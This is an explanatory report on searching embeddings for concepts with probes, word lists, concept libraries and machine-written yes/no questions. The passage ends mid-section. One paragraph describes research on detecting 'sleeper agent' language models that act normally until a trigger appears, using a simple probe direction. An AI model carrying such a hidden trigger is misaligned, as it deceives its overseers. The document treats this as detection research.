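# Searching embeddings for unknown concepts with machine-generated questions

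## What it means to search an embedding for concepts

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model assigns to a text, an image or some other input. A list of *d* numbers marks a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and in a good embedding nearby points represent inputs with similar meanings. People use embeddings mostly to compare things. A search engine, for instance, embeds a query and a collection of documents, then returns the documents whose points are closest to the query's.

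The numbers have no labels, because training adjusts the model until the comparisons turn out well, and nobody assigns a concept such as politeness to a particular number. *LDIR* (2025), a paper on more readable text embeddings, writes the list as $[v_1, v_2, \dots, v_d]$ and says that the meaning of any single $v_i$ is hard to determine. The same is true of the internal activations that a model computes on the way to its output. In this report, a *representation* is either an embedding or a set of these activations, and the *subject model* is the model whose representation someone is trying to understand.

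### Concepts and probes

A concept is a property that someone can state in words and that an input has, lacks, or has to a degree. Examples in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) range from words starting with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. A *concept question* is a yes/no question about such a property, such as "Is the text about health?"

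A concept can be present in a representation in a strong or a weak sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses the strong sense when it reserves the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts the concept and causally affects what the model does. Searches of embeddings usually use the weak sense, in which a concept is present if a simple rule can recover the answer to its question from the vector.

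The usual simple rule is a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the input as having the concept if the total is high enough. The weights define a direction in the space, and inputs further along that direction get higher totals. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the version best known from image models, the concept activation vector. A person collects examples with and without the concept, fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations, and uses the direction perpendicular to that boundary to represent the concept.

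A probe's weights are fitted by comparing its output with a known yes or no for every training input, and no such answers exist for a question nobody has thought of. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists the choice of what to probe for among the method's assumptions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say more bluntly in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing can find only the concepts researchers were already looking for.

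Trying every possible set of labels can't replace asking questions. Eight texts can be labelled yes or no in $2^8 = 256$ ways, and a thousand texts in $2^{1000}$. The main obstacle, though, is that a linear probe can fit any labelling of 1,000 texts in a 1,000-dimensional embedding, including the outcome of a thousand coin tosses. This is because a flat boundary in *d* dimensions can split up to *d* + 1 points in every possible way, barring coincidences such as three points on one line. A concept differs from an arbitrary labelling in that a short sentence generates its labels, including those for texts nobody has looked at yet, so the search has to run over sentences.

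Overlooking even one concept can matter a great deal. Yeh and colleagues construct a model whose output depends only on whether the number of heads among *m* coin flips is odd. Someone who has identified all but one of the flips can do no better than guess the output. The completeness score that Yeh and colleagues propose for a set of concepts falls to zero in this case, which shows that something is missing but not what it is.

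### The loop

Most of the methods share a loop with four steps: propose, answer, score and refine. A *proposer* suggests candidate concepts, usually as yes/no questions. It may be a word list, a prompted language model or a model trained for the job. An *answerer*, which could be a person but is nearly always a language model, answers each question for each input, using the input itself and not its vector. A *scorer*, which is just a rule, measures how well the answers fit the subject model's vectors. The proposer then takes the candidates and their scores and writes narrower or different candidates for the next round.

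Much of this loop is older than its use on embeddings. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) started from two groups of texts. GPT-3 saw a few samples from each and completed a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and a separate question-answering model, UnifiedQA, checked the resulting hypothesis on a larger sample. The checking turned out to be necessary. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) collected 60 hypotheses for each pair of text collections, and many of them were no more often true of the one collection than of the other. To aim the procedure at an embedding, one puts the subject model's vectors where the two groups were and changes the scorer to match. (A neighbouring line of work, question-answer embeddings, uses the yes/no answers themselves as the vector.)

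The 2022 system used one model to propose and another to check. Today a single language model often does both, which is convenient, but if it misinterprets a concept, the error can affect both the question and the answers.

### A scoring rule

Let $e_M(x)$ be the embedding that subject model *M* assigns to input *x*, and let $a_q(x)$ be the answer to question *q*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Split the inputs in two. On the training part, fit a linear probe that predicts $a_q(x)$ from $e_M(x)$; its output is $s(x) = w \cdot e_M(x) + b$. Then set the training part aside and compute $s(x)$ for the held-out inputs, which played no role in the fitting. If *P* is the set of held-out inputs with answer 1 and *N* the set with answer 0, the score of *q* is

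$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{x \in P} \sum_{x' \in N} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s(x) > s(x')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(x) = s(x')] \Big).$$

The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" input above a randomly chosen "no" input, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of "yes" inputs that the probe labels "yes" against the share of "no" inputs that it labels "yes" by mistake, as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under this curve equals the probability above.

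AUC is a better measure than accuracy when a concept is rare. If 2% of the texts are about health, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. Feldhus and Kopf list AUC, which they call AUROC, alongside other scoring methods, namely correlations, steering tests and human ratings.

The answerer's mistakes also lower the score. If a vector records the true answer perfectly, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the answerer gets one answer in ten wrong at random, the AUC is about 0.90 instead of 1. A middling score may therefore be due to a vague question as much as to a poor fit.

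### Eight sentences

The sentences and vectors below are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

| Sentence | Vector | About health? | Phrased as a question? | Mentions an animal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training* | | | | |
| Does exercise lower blood pressure? | (9, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog bites can cause infection. | (7, 6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Where do penguins nest? | (1, 5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The train leaves at noon. | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
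| *Held out* | | | | |
| Do cats trigger asthma? | (8, 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccines prevent measles. | (6, 6) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who won the election? | (2, 5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The horse crossed the bridge. | (4, 6) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the probe, take the simplest recipe there is: average the "yes" vectors, average the "no" vectors, and use the difference as the direction *w*. (The constant *b* shifts every output equally and has no effect on a ranking.)

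For health, the training averages are (8, 4) and (2, 4), so *w* = (6, 0) and only the first number affects the score. The held-out health sentences score 48 and 36, and the other two score 12 and 24. The yes sentence scores higher in all four yes–no pairs, so the AUC is 1.

For animals, the averages are (4, 5.5) and (6, 2.5), so *w* = (−2, 3). In training, both sentences with animals (4 and 13) score higher than both without (−12 and 3). On the held-out sentences, the cats and the horse score 8 and 10, the vaccines 6, and the election 11. The sentence with an animal scores higher in only two of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. A line can split four points like these in 14 of the 16 possible ways, so the perfect fit in training meant very little, which is why the score uses held-out inputs. No line can separate all eight sentences correctly, because the vaccines lie directly between the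 horse and the dog.

For question form, *w* = (0, −1), and the held-out AUC is again 0.5.

The vectors separate only health among the three concepts, so a refining step would next try narrower questions such as "Is it about disease?" But four held-out sentences are far too few to trust this result. Random outputs would rank both "yes" sentences above both "no" sentences one time in six, so with three independent questions, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by luck is about 42%. Real searches use many more inputs, but they also try many more questions, so the multiple-testing problem of searching by hand recurs on a larger scale.

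### What the score licenses

A high held-out AUC on enough inputs shows that the answer can be read from the vector, but not that anything uses it. If we divide the first number in every vector of the table by a thousand, (9, 2) becomes (0.009, 2). The ranking for health doesn't change, so the AUC is still 1, but the distances between sentences now depend almost entirely on the second number, and a search engine that uses distance would practically ignore health. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a layer's internal activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

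A high score also doesn't show that the question is worded correctly. "Could this sentence appear in a medical leaflet?" would get the same eight answers as the health question and therefore the same AUC. We can distinguish two questions only by using inputs on which their answers differ. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar problem found by Levinstein and Herrmann, who took probes that supposedly detected whether a statement was true and tested them on negated statements. The probes did badly, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that they had probably detected some other property that correlated with truth in the training sets. The 2025 paper replies that a successful probe still provides correlational information about its target, and that not every correlation is spurious. That seems fair, but a correlation doesn't establish which concept the probe has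 found.

Even a near-perfect score doesn't show that the words used to find a direction describe it correctly. Barez and colleagues recount how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The detector used a direction computed as a difference of two averages, as in the toy example. Even a prompt as generic as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered yes and no, could produce a direction that picked out the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained this by suggesting that triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart that many directions separate them. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the words behind any one direction are the correct description.

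*Excess Separability* (2026) calls a low probe score weak evidence that a property is absent from the representation, since it shows only that a *linear* probe could not recover the property at the chosen point in the model. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers commonly infer absence from poor probe performance. In the table, the two training sentences in question form sit at opposite corners of a four-sided figure, with the two statements at the other corners, so a curved boundary could separate the questions from the statements but a straight line could not.

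### Where the candidates come from

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) yields candidate concepts without any question. It is a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the representation *h* into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises large entries in *z* and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary entries have no names, so a person or a language model still has to look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and guess what they have in common.

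Researchers disagree about where candidate concepts should come from. Some start with a fixed vocabulary of words or concepts and score every entry. Others prompt a language model with sample inputs and let it write the questions. A third group trains the generator itself, rewarding it for proposing concepts that score well. A fourth starts with the geometry of the representation, finding directions or clusters without using words and naming them afterwards. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) takes this last approach, using labels from a language model that it treats only as hypotheses.

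## Starting from a fixed list of concepts

The simplest proposer is a list made before anyone looks at the subject model, such as a dictionary, an encyclopedia's category system, or a library of concepts that researchers compiled for the purpose. The scores don't change the list, so the search is a single pass instead of a loop.

The main advantage of a fixed list is that it takes little computation. If the subject model accepts text, a researcher can feed it the name of a concept and get a vector in the same space as the vectors for everything else. Comparing "health" with a document then takes one multiplication per dimension, with no probe to fit and no need for a language model to answer questions about each document. The results are also repeatable, because the same list and the same model always give the same scores, whereas a prompted language model may write different questions each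 time. And since every subject model is tested with the same list, a difference between two models' results can't come from a difference in the questions. Finally, someone who scores 3,000 entries knows in advance that there will be 3,000 chances of a false hit, and can set the threshold accordingly.

### Conceptualization over an ontology

Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, gave an early and quite general version of this approach. Their list comes from an ontology, a catalogue that links broad concepts to narrower ones. They used Wikipedia's categories, where Public health, for example, is a subcategory of Health.

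The conversion has two steps. First, the subject model *f* embeds the name of every concept $c_i$, which gives a vector $\hat{c}_i$. Then, for a text with vector *l*, the algorithm computes the similarity between *l* and each of these vectors and lists the results:

$$\text{CES}(l) = \big(\text{sim}(l, \hat{c}_1), \dots, \text{sim}(l, \hat{c}_n)\big).$$

CES stands for "conceptualizing embedding spaces". The natural similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, so one matrix multiplication converts a text's vector into *n* concept scores. CES requires only a black box that turns text into vectors. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the three highest-scoring concepts were Viruses, Disease outbreaks and Virus taxonomy.

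The ontology also solves a problem of size. Wikipedia's category graph, as Simhi and Markovitch processed it, has 37 concepts one step below the root, 706 at two steps and 3,467 at three. Most of the detail at the third level is useless for any particular collection of texts, so they grow the list selectively:

1. Start with the 37 broadest concepts.
2. Convert a sample of the texts to concept scores and average them.
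3. Take the concept with the highest average and add its best children, using a score that measures how well each child fits with its siblings.
4. Repeat until the list reaches the size the user asked for.

A collection of medical abstracts thus ends up with fine medical categories and only coarse ones for sport. If the texts have class labels, the algorithm also favours concepts that are the top match for texts from several classes, since a finer division might separate them. (By default the parent stays on the list after its children join it.)

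### Do the concept scores reflect the embedding?

Simhi and Markovitch first trained pairs of classifiers, one on the original vectors and the other on the concept scores, and counted how often the two made the same prediction. They studied a version of RoBERTa adapted to sentences, using 768 concepts and seven collections of texts sorted by topic. With random forests, which take a vote among many small decision trees, agreement ranged from 61% on a set of 20 newsgroups to 96% on BBC News. With classifiers that copy the label of the nearest training examples, it ranged from 75% to 98%.

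High agreement is easier to get than it sounds, as they point out. Suppose someone names each of the original 768 numbers with a random English word. A classifier trained on the renamed numbers makes the same predictions as before, and the names are readable, but they don't describe what the numbers represent.

So they ran a second test with people. Three graduate students saw only the top three concepts for a document and chose which of two classes it belonged to. The test measured how often their majority vote matched the prediction of a classifier trained on the original vectors. For each of four collections, the test set had ten documents that the classifier had labeled correctly and ten that it had mislabeled, except that Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, had only seven mislabeled documents.

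| Collection | Students' agreement with random forest | Students' agreement with nearest-centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BBC News | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Ohsumed | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Yahoo | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Half of the 20 documents in the random-forest test were ones the classifier got wrong, so someone who always chose the true class would match it on only ten. On AG News the students matched it on 17, so they must have repeated at least seven of its ten mistakes, having seen only three phrases per document. That's good evidence that the phrases reflect the contents of the vector and not just the document's topic, although some of those documents may have been misleading to anyone. The Yahoo result, 13 out of 20, is much weaker, since coin tosses would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

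A third test used embedding models instead of students and compared CES with the rival approach of giving each dimension of the embedding its own word or concept. CES did better in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The subject models in these experiments are now several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But one example shows well how identical questions can be used to compare models. For the text "FC Barcelona", the model SBERT scored highest on Government of Spain, Spanish people and Catalan culture, while another, Sentence-T5, scored highest on three sports categories. Simhi and Markovitch then checked this in the original embeddings. In SBERT's, "FC Barcelona" was closer to "politics in Spain" than to the name of an American football team, the Miami Dolphins, and in Sentence-T5's the order was reversed.

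The RoBERTa model's top three concepts for the same text were Teams, Sport by city and Saints. Several sports clubs are called the Saints, which is probably why the model's vector for the word is close to sport, but someone reading the output would more likely think of religion. CES uses the subject model's vector for a concept's name as the direction for that concept, and doesn't check whether a human reader would understand the name in the same sense.

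### Reading image embeddings with word lists

An ordinary image model doesn't take text as input, so its embeddings can't be compared with the names of concepts. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, makes this comparison possible with two networks, one that embeds images and one that embeds text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image gets a vector similar to that of its own caption but not to that of a different image's caption. CLIP can therefore describe an image by finding which words in a list have the vectors most similar to the image's, and it can classify images the same way by using class names as the list.

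But ranking words by similarity tends to give repetitive descriptions. In an invented example, three words have vectors of length 1 (up to rounding): dog (1, 0, 0), puppy (0.9, 0, 0.44) and grass (0, 1, 0). A picture of a dog on a lawn has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its similarity is 0.8 with dog, 0.72 with puppy and 0.6 with grass, so the top two words are near-synonyms and the lawn is left out.

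SpLiCE, a method that Usha Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by looking for a short sum of words that rebuilds the vector. If the columns of *C* are the word vectors and *z* is the image's vector, SpLiCE chooses the weights *w* that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1.$$

The two terms and λ work as in a sparse autoencoder, but the dictionary consists of words from the start, so nobody has to name its entries afterwards. No weight may be negative, since a picture that is "minus 0.3 bicycle" would be hard to interpret. In the example, with a very small λ, the solution is about 0.8 dog + 0.6 grass. Puppy gets no weight because dog has already accounted for what the two share. (Real CLIP vectors need some preparation first, because images and texts occupy separate regions of the space. SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from the images and the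 average text vector from the words.)

DN-CBM, short for "Discover-then-Name Concept Bottleneck Model", reverses the order. Sukrut Rao and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings without using any words, and only then turned to a vocabulary. Each learned feature *j* has a direction $d_j$ in the embedding space, and it gets the name

$$\text{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; \cos\big(d_j, t(v)\big),$$

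where *V* is the vocabulary and *t*(*v*) is CLIP's vector for the word *v*. A simple classifier then sorts images using only the strengths of the named features, which is the "bottleneck". Here the list doesn't limit what the method can find, only what it can call it. That is a real improvement, but there is always a nearest word, even if it isn't near. A feature that responds to photographs taken from above may well end up as "drone" or "map". The cosine gives some warning of a poor name, though a weak one, because even good matches between images and words in CLIP have fairly low cosines.

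### From word lists to a library

By 2026 the lists had become larger and more detailed. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 33,732 concepts that they built at the company Guide Labs. They considered using an existing dictionary of 40,000 frequent words, but single words can't express a topic that takes several sentences to develop, or a specialist idea such as clipping gradients in recurrent networks. Each entry in their library has a short label and a one-sentence description.

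They started from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million passages of a few sentences each. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tagged every passage with attributes such as topic, purpose and tone, using different fields for mathematics and code. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

To turn the tags into concepts, Madsen and colleagues embedded them and grouped them into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would land together. Mistral rated the coherence of each cluster at its centre, at random points and at its edge, and about 17,000 clusters failed. For each of the rest, Mistral wrote a label and a description from a sample of the tags. Many of these entries were still near-duplicates. Madsen and colleagues therefore embedded the descriptions, linked each entry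 to close neighbours with a cosine above 0.95, found communities in the resulting network and had a language model write a single entry for each community. They repeated this with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85. The first pass left about 39,000 concepts and the last about 33,700. (Their own breakdown of the 33,732 includes some 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment-related content, which came from separate lists and not from the clusters.)

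Madsen and colleagues used a language model to check whether the concepts are present in the passages they are attached to. It rated 12.2 million pairs of concept and passage from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.50. They count a score of at least 2 as a success, and 98% of the pairs reached it. But the instructions define 2 as "weakly present" or tangentially related, so the 98% is weak evidence that the concepts fit their passages. The judge was also Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the same model that had written the tags and labels. People rated a sample of passages too, and on matched items their scores were about 0.4 points higher than the model's, which is reassuring, but the sample had only 50 passages. For the full training corpus, a smaller model assigned the concepts, and its choices averaged only 2.94.

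In a separate study, Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest *lift*, meaning how much more common a word is in passages with the concept than in text generally. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name, and rated how clearly the words formed one concept. They judged that the words formed one concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the similar concept was chosen. I would trust the labelling procedure on this evidence, but as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every entry is reliable.

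### A model with the list built in

Guide Labs did not use the library to read an existing embedding. It trained a new language model, Steerling-8B, whose internal representation has a slot for every concept on the list. Just before the model produces its output, it splits the representation *h* into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The known part $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of one learned vector for each concept in the library, and the model learns when each concept should be active from labels on the training text. The unknown part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains, so the equation holds however bad the concepts are. Guide Labs deleted the residual at random during training so that the model would have to rely on the concepts instead.

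The model includes unknown concepts because a fixed set of labelled concepts can't capture everything in a text. During training, the target for $\hat{u}$ is what is left of *h* after subtracting the correct known concepts, and a penalty discourages $\hat{u}$ from duplicating the known concepts. The number of unknown concepts, 101,196, is exactly three times the size of the library, a design choice rather than a measure of how many the model needs. In trials with a smaller model, using five times the size of the library brought no measurable gain.

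Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples of the concepts in the extra slots. One responds to British spelling, another to "you" in six languages, and others to typing errors, to numbers written out as words, and to broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a file. The company identified them by looking at the words or word fragments that each concept's vector makes most likely in the output. It scored the extra concepts as somewhat less coherent than the listed ones, mostly around 0.20–0.30 instead of 0.35–0.45. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, but it based its ratings on the top words and the labels, so the ratings don't show that the labels are complete.

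### What nobody thought to list

A fixed list can't contain concepts that nobody thought of. Simhi and Markovitch had a mild version of this problem. They tested only on collections sorted by topic, because their Wikipedia categories lacked the concepts needed for a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The Steerling examples are stronger evidence of the problem, because the library was large and included tone and style. Few people would think to list broken Unicode as a concept, but representing it is useful to a language model trained on web pages.

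Defenders of lists can reply that a list doesn't have to be complete if we can see where it falls short. Whether we can see this depends on the method. CES doesn't show when a list falls short, because three concepts always come out on top, however poorly they fit. When Simhi and Markovitch traced the text "Government" through the layers of BERT, an older language model, the top concepts in the final layer were Transport, Medicine and Corruption. These may reflect something about BERT, or nothing on the list may have fitted, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. SpLiCE, by contrast, leaves a measurable error. If we remove grass from the toy vocabulary, the best description of the picture is 0.8 dog, with a remainder of (0, 0.6, 0). That remainder accounts for 36% of the vector's squared length, a clear sign that something is missing. Someone could collect the pictures with the largest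 remainders and look for what they have in common.

I find this reply convincing when the residual is large, but a small residual proves much less. Suppose the vocabulary lacks grass but contains frog (0, 0.8, 0.6) and tennis (0, 0.8, −0.6), both related to green. Then 0.8 dog + 0.375 frog + 0.375 tennis rebuilds the picture's vector exactly, so the residual is zero even though the description is wrong. The risk grows with the vocabulary, because a list with many more words than the embedding has dimensions offers many ways to make up for a missing word. A larger λ discourages such combinations, but it also leaves a bigger residual when the list is fine, so the size of the residual depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

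Something similar can happen inside a model like Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The residual wouldn't show this, because the gender information is in a listed concept whose label is incomplete. Their training method is meant to prevent this, for instance by giving the model the correct labels instead of its own guesses early in training.

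The published figures for Steerling-8B don't show how much the list covers either. After the second stage of training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the output on average, measured by the size of each part's contribution to the score of the predicted word, and the residual accounted for the other 12% or so. But the 87.6% combines the 33,732 listed concepts with the 101,196 unlisted ones, so the list's own share could be large or small. Removing the residual would have raised the figure to 100% by construction. Guide Labs tried this in a smaller model and decided against it because performance suffered too much, so the residual isn't just noise.

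The objection also needs rewording for a library like this one, because Mistral, rather than a person, generated most of its entries, passage by passage, and the list became fixed only afterwards. Such a library can't contain a concept that Mistral never wrote down as a tag, or one that later steps filtered out or merged away. Madsen and colleagues designed the first stage to produce too many tags because duplicates can be merged later but a missing concept can't be recovered. Their relevance ratings don't test whether this worked, since the judge saw only the concepts assigned to a passage and didn't check for missing ones.

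## Letting a language model write the questions

A prompted language model can generate any question that people can put into a sentence, rather than choosing from a fixed list. It can write "Does the text contain garbled characters?" as easily as "Is the text about health?", and nobody has to think of either in advance. The questions are also immediately understandable. A method that names features from a vocabulary may have to label a feature for aerial photographs "drone", but a language model can write "Was the picture taken from above?"

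Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, make this case for images from self-driving cars. Engineers already have timestamps, locations and object labels for these images, but an analysis based on them is limited to the labels someone defined beforehand. Truetsch and colleagues instead ask for a sentence that is truer of one set of images than of another. They need the second set because a description of thousands of street scenes on their own is either trivial ("there are cars") or endless.

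They also point out that many real differences are sparse. If pink cars came into fashion, they would appear in this year's images and hardly at all in older ones, but most cars in both sets would still be some other colour. A proposer that looks at a small sample can easily miss such a difference. If 5% of the images have a property, a sample of 20 has about a 36% chance of containing no examples and a 38% chance of containing only one. A language model can express nearly any concept, but the concepts it proposes depend heavily on which inputs it sees.

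### Questions as dimensions

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, introduced question-answering embeddings, or QA-Emb. Each number in a QA-Emb vector is a language model's answer to one yes/no question, such as "Does the input mention time?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A set *Q* of *d* questions thus turns a text *x* into a vector $v_Q(x) \in \{0,1\}^d$. Since the language model itself stays fixed, training such an embedding means choosing the questions. If $Y^{(i)}$ is whatever one wants to predict about text $x^{(i)}$, the ideal choice solves

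$$\min_{Q} \; \min_{\theta} \; \Big[ \sum_i \big\|Y^{(i)} - \theta^\top v_Q(x^{(i)})\big\| + \lambda \|\theta\|_2 \Big].$$

The inner minimisation is an ordinary regression that finds a weight θ for each answer. The outer one searches over every possible set of yes/no questions, which nobody knows how to do directly. Benara and colleagues instead generated 674 questions by giving GPT-4 six prompts, which asked it, for instance, to draw on its knowledge of neuroscience or to summarise examples from the data. They then selected among the questions using a regression that pushes many weights to zero. They also describe a version with feedback, in which the language model writes new questions about the texts with the largest prediction errors.

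The neuroscience prompt made sense because *Y* was brain activity, recorded while three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. The task was to predict the response of each small region of the brain from the ten words before each moment. On held-out stories, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recorded responses. This was 26% better than Eng1000, an established set of 985 features based on which words occur together, and 5% better than BERT, but 7% worse than the best of several LLaMA models. For one listener, just 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000. The language models are long out of date, so the result now matters mainly as the first good evidence that a few dozen readable questions can replace hundreds of word statistics.

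This experiment studies brain responses, but the same formula can be applied to a text embedding. If *Y* is the subject model's vector $e_M(x)$, the search looks for the questions whose answers best rebuild that vector. Benara and colleagues mention explaining the representations of language models as a possible use. This search would predict the vector from the answers, whereas a linear probe predicts the answer from the vector, and the two methods can give different results. In the eight-sentence example, dividing the first number of every vector by a thousand left the AUC for health at 1. After that change, the health question would add almost nothing to a regression from answers to vectors, because health would account for almost none of the variation in the vectors. That result is arguably more useful to a researcher who wants to know what an embedding mostly records.

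The method also depends on correct answers. Benara and colleagues tested several language models as answerers on 54 yes/no datasets. Average accuracy was high, but the lowest score was on a question that sounds easy, whether a text is about maths research. The "no" texts came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes to most of them.

### Questions from contrasts

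Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that prompts of this kind produce generic questions, many of which get a yes for so many texts that they separate very little. Their system, CQG-MBQA (Contrastive Question Generation – Multi-task Binary Question Answering), shows the language model which texts a question should separate.

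Their toy example has four groups of animals: whales and dolphins, sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. The question "Does it live in water?" is too broad to single out the whales and dolphins because sharks do too, and "Is it a mammal?" also includes the deer. Of the four groups, only whales and dolphins get a yes to "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" That question also applies to animals outside the example, such as bats.

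The full procedure has four steps:

1. Embed 6.8 million texts with an existing model, AnglE, and sort the vectors into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, draw 6 texts from inside it (positives), 18 from the three nearest clusters (hard negatives) and 18 from the remaining clusters (easy negatives).
3. Show all 42 texts to GPT-4o-mini and ask for ten simple questions whose answer is yes for every positive and no for every negative.
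4. Test each question on a new random sample, keep the best ones, and drop any that nearly repeat a question already kept.

The prompt also discourages "and" and "or". Without this instruction, GPT-4o-mini tended to join two conditions that happened to fit the positives instead of identifying something the texts had in common.

The test in step 4 uses five positive probes, three hard negatives and two easy negatives. The language model answers the question for all ten, and the score is

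$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{yes answers among positives}}{5} - \frac{\text{yes answers among negatives}}{5}.$$

A question that gets a yes for 4 of the 5 positives and 1 of the 5 negatives scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the animal example, suppose the three hard negatives are sharks and rays, and the two easy ones are a deer and an eagle. The question about water scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the one about echolocation scores 1. Both would score 1 if all the negatives were easy, so the hard negatives are needed to distinguish the two questions.

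With only ten probes, though, the test is noisy. A question that is unrelated to the cluster and gets a yes for half of all texts will score 0.6 or more about 5.5% of the time. Among ten independent questions like that, the chance that at least one does so is about 43%. GPT-4o-mini's questions are surely better than that, since the model was given the texts, but with so few probes, the top score among ten questions will still overstate that question's quality.

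Sun and colleagues kept up to four questions per cluster and ended up with 9,614, fewer than two per cluster on average. The answers to these questions form the new embedding. (Small classifiers on top of AnglE, trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, supply most of them, because asking a language model every time would cost far too much.)

The table gives average scores on standard benchmarks, each on its own 0–100 scale. BM25 is a classic search formula that matches words. The QA-Emb row shows results for an adaptation by Sun and colleagues.

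| Method | Sentence similarity | Retrieval | Clustering | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA | 77.6 | 32.8 | 35.5 | 70.7 |
| QA-Emb, adapted | 65.2 | 19.1 | 29.0 | 65.0 |
| AnglE | 85.9 | 59.8 | 42.1 | 75.6 |
| BM25 | – | 48.0 | – | – |

CQG-MBQA scores fairly close to AnglE on everything except retrieval, where it also scores far below BM25. Retrieval often depends on details such as a particular name, and general yes/no questions probably miss most of them. The comparison with QA-Emb needs some care, because Benara and colleagues designed their prompts for one task at a time, but Sun and colleagues replaced them with a single general prompt.

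The contrasts explain surprisingly little of the 12-point gap in sentence similarity. When Sun and colleagues took the negatives out of the prompt and asked only that the answer be no for articles in general, the score fell from 77.6 to 76.6. Removing the hard negatives from both the prompt and the test lowered it to 75.3, and skipping the test lowered it to 76.0. All of these versions stay at least ten points ahead of the adapted QA-Emb, which showed the language model 42 texts drawn at random. Most of the benefit probably comes from showing the model a group of similar texts, found using the embedding.

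The scores also qualify the description "readable at once". To see why two texts count as similar, a person has to read the questions answered yes for both. An average pair in the sentence-similarity datasets has 449 of these, compared with 1,467 for the adapted QA-Emb. Each question takes a second to read, but few people would read 449. Some questions are also unclear. One of the 9,614 is "Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables?" The answer was yes for the title of a trial on cocoa and cognition and no for a title about dark chocolate and blood pressure. It is hard to say what we learn about either title from these answers.

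### Feedback without training

CQG-MBQA discards bad questions, but the prompts to GPT-4o-mini don't include feedback on which ones were discarded. Zhao and Mac Aodha (2025), in *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search*, add this kind of feedback to the prompt. Their system, ITGC, sorts unlabelled images by a criterion the user names, such as colour or bird species.

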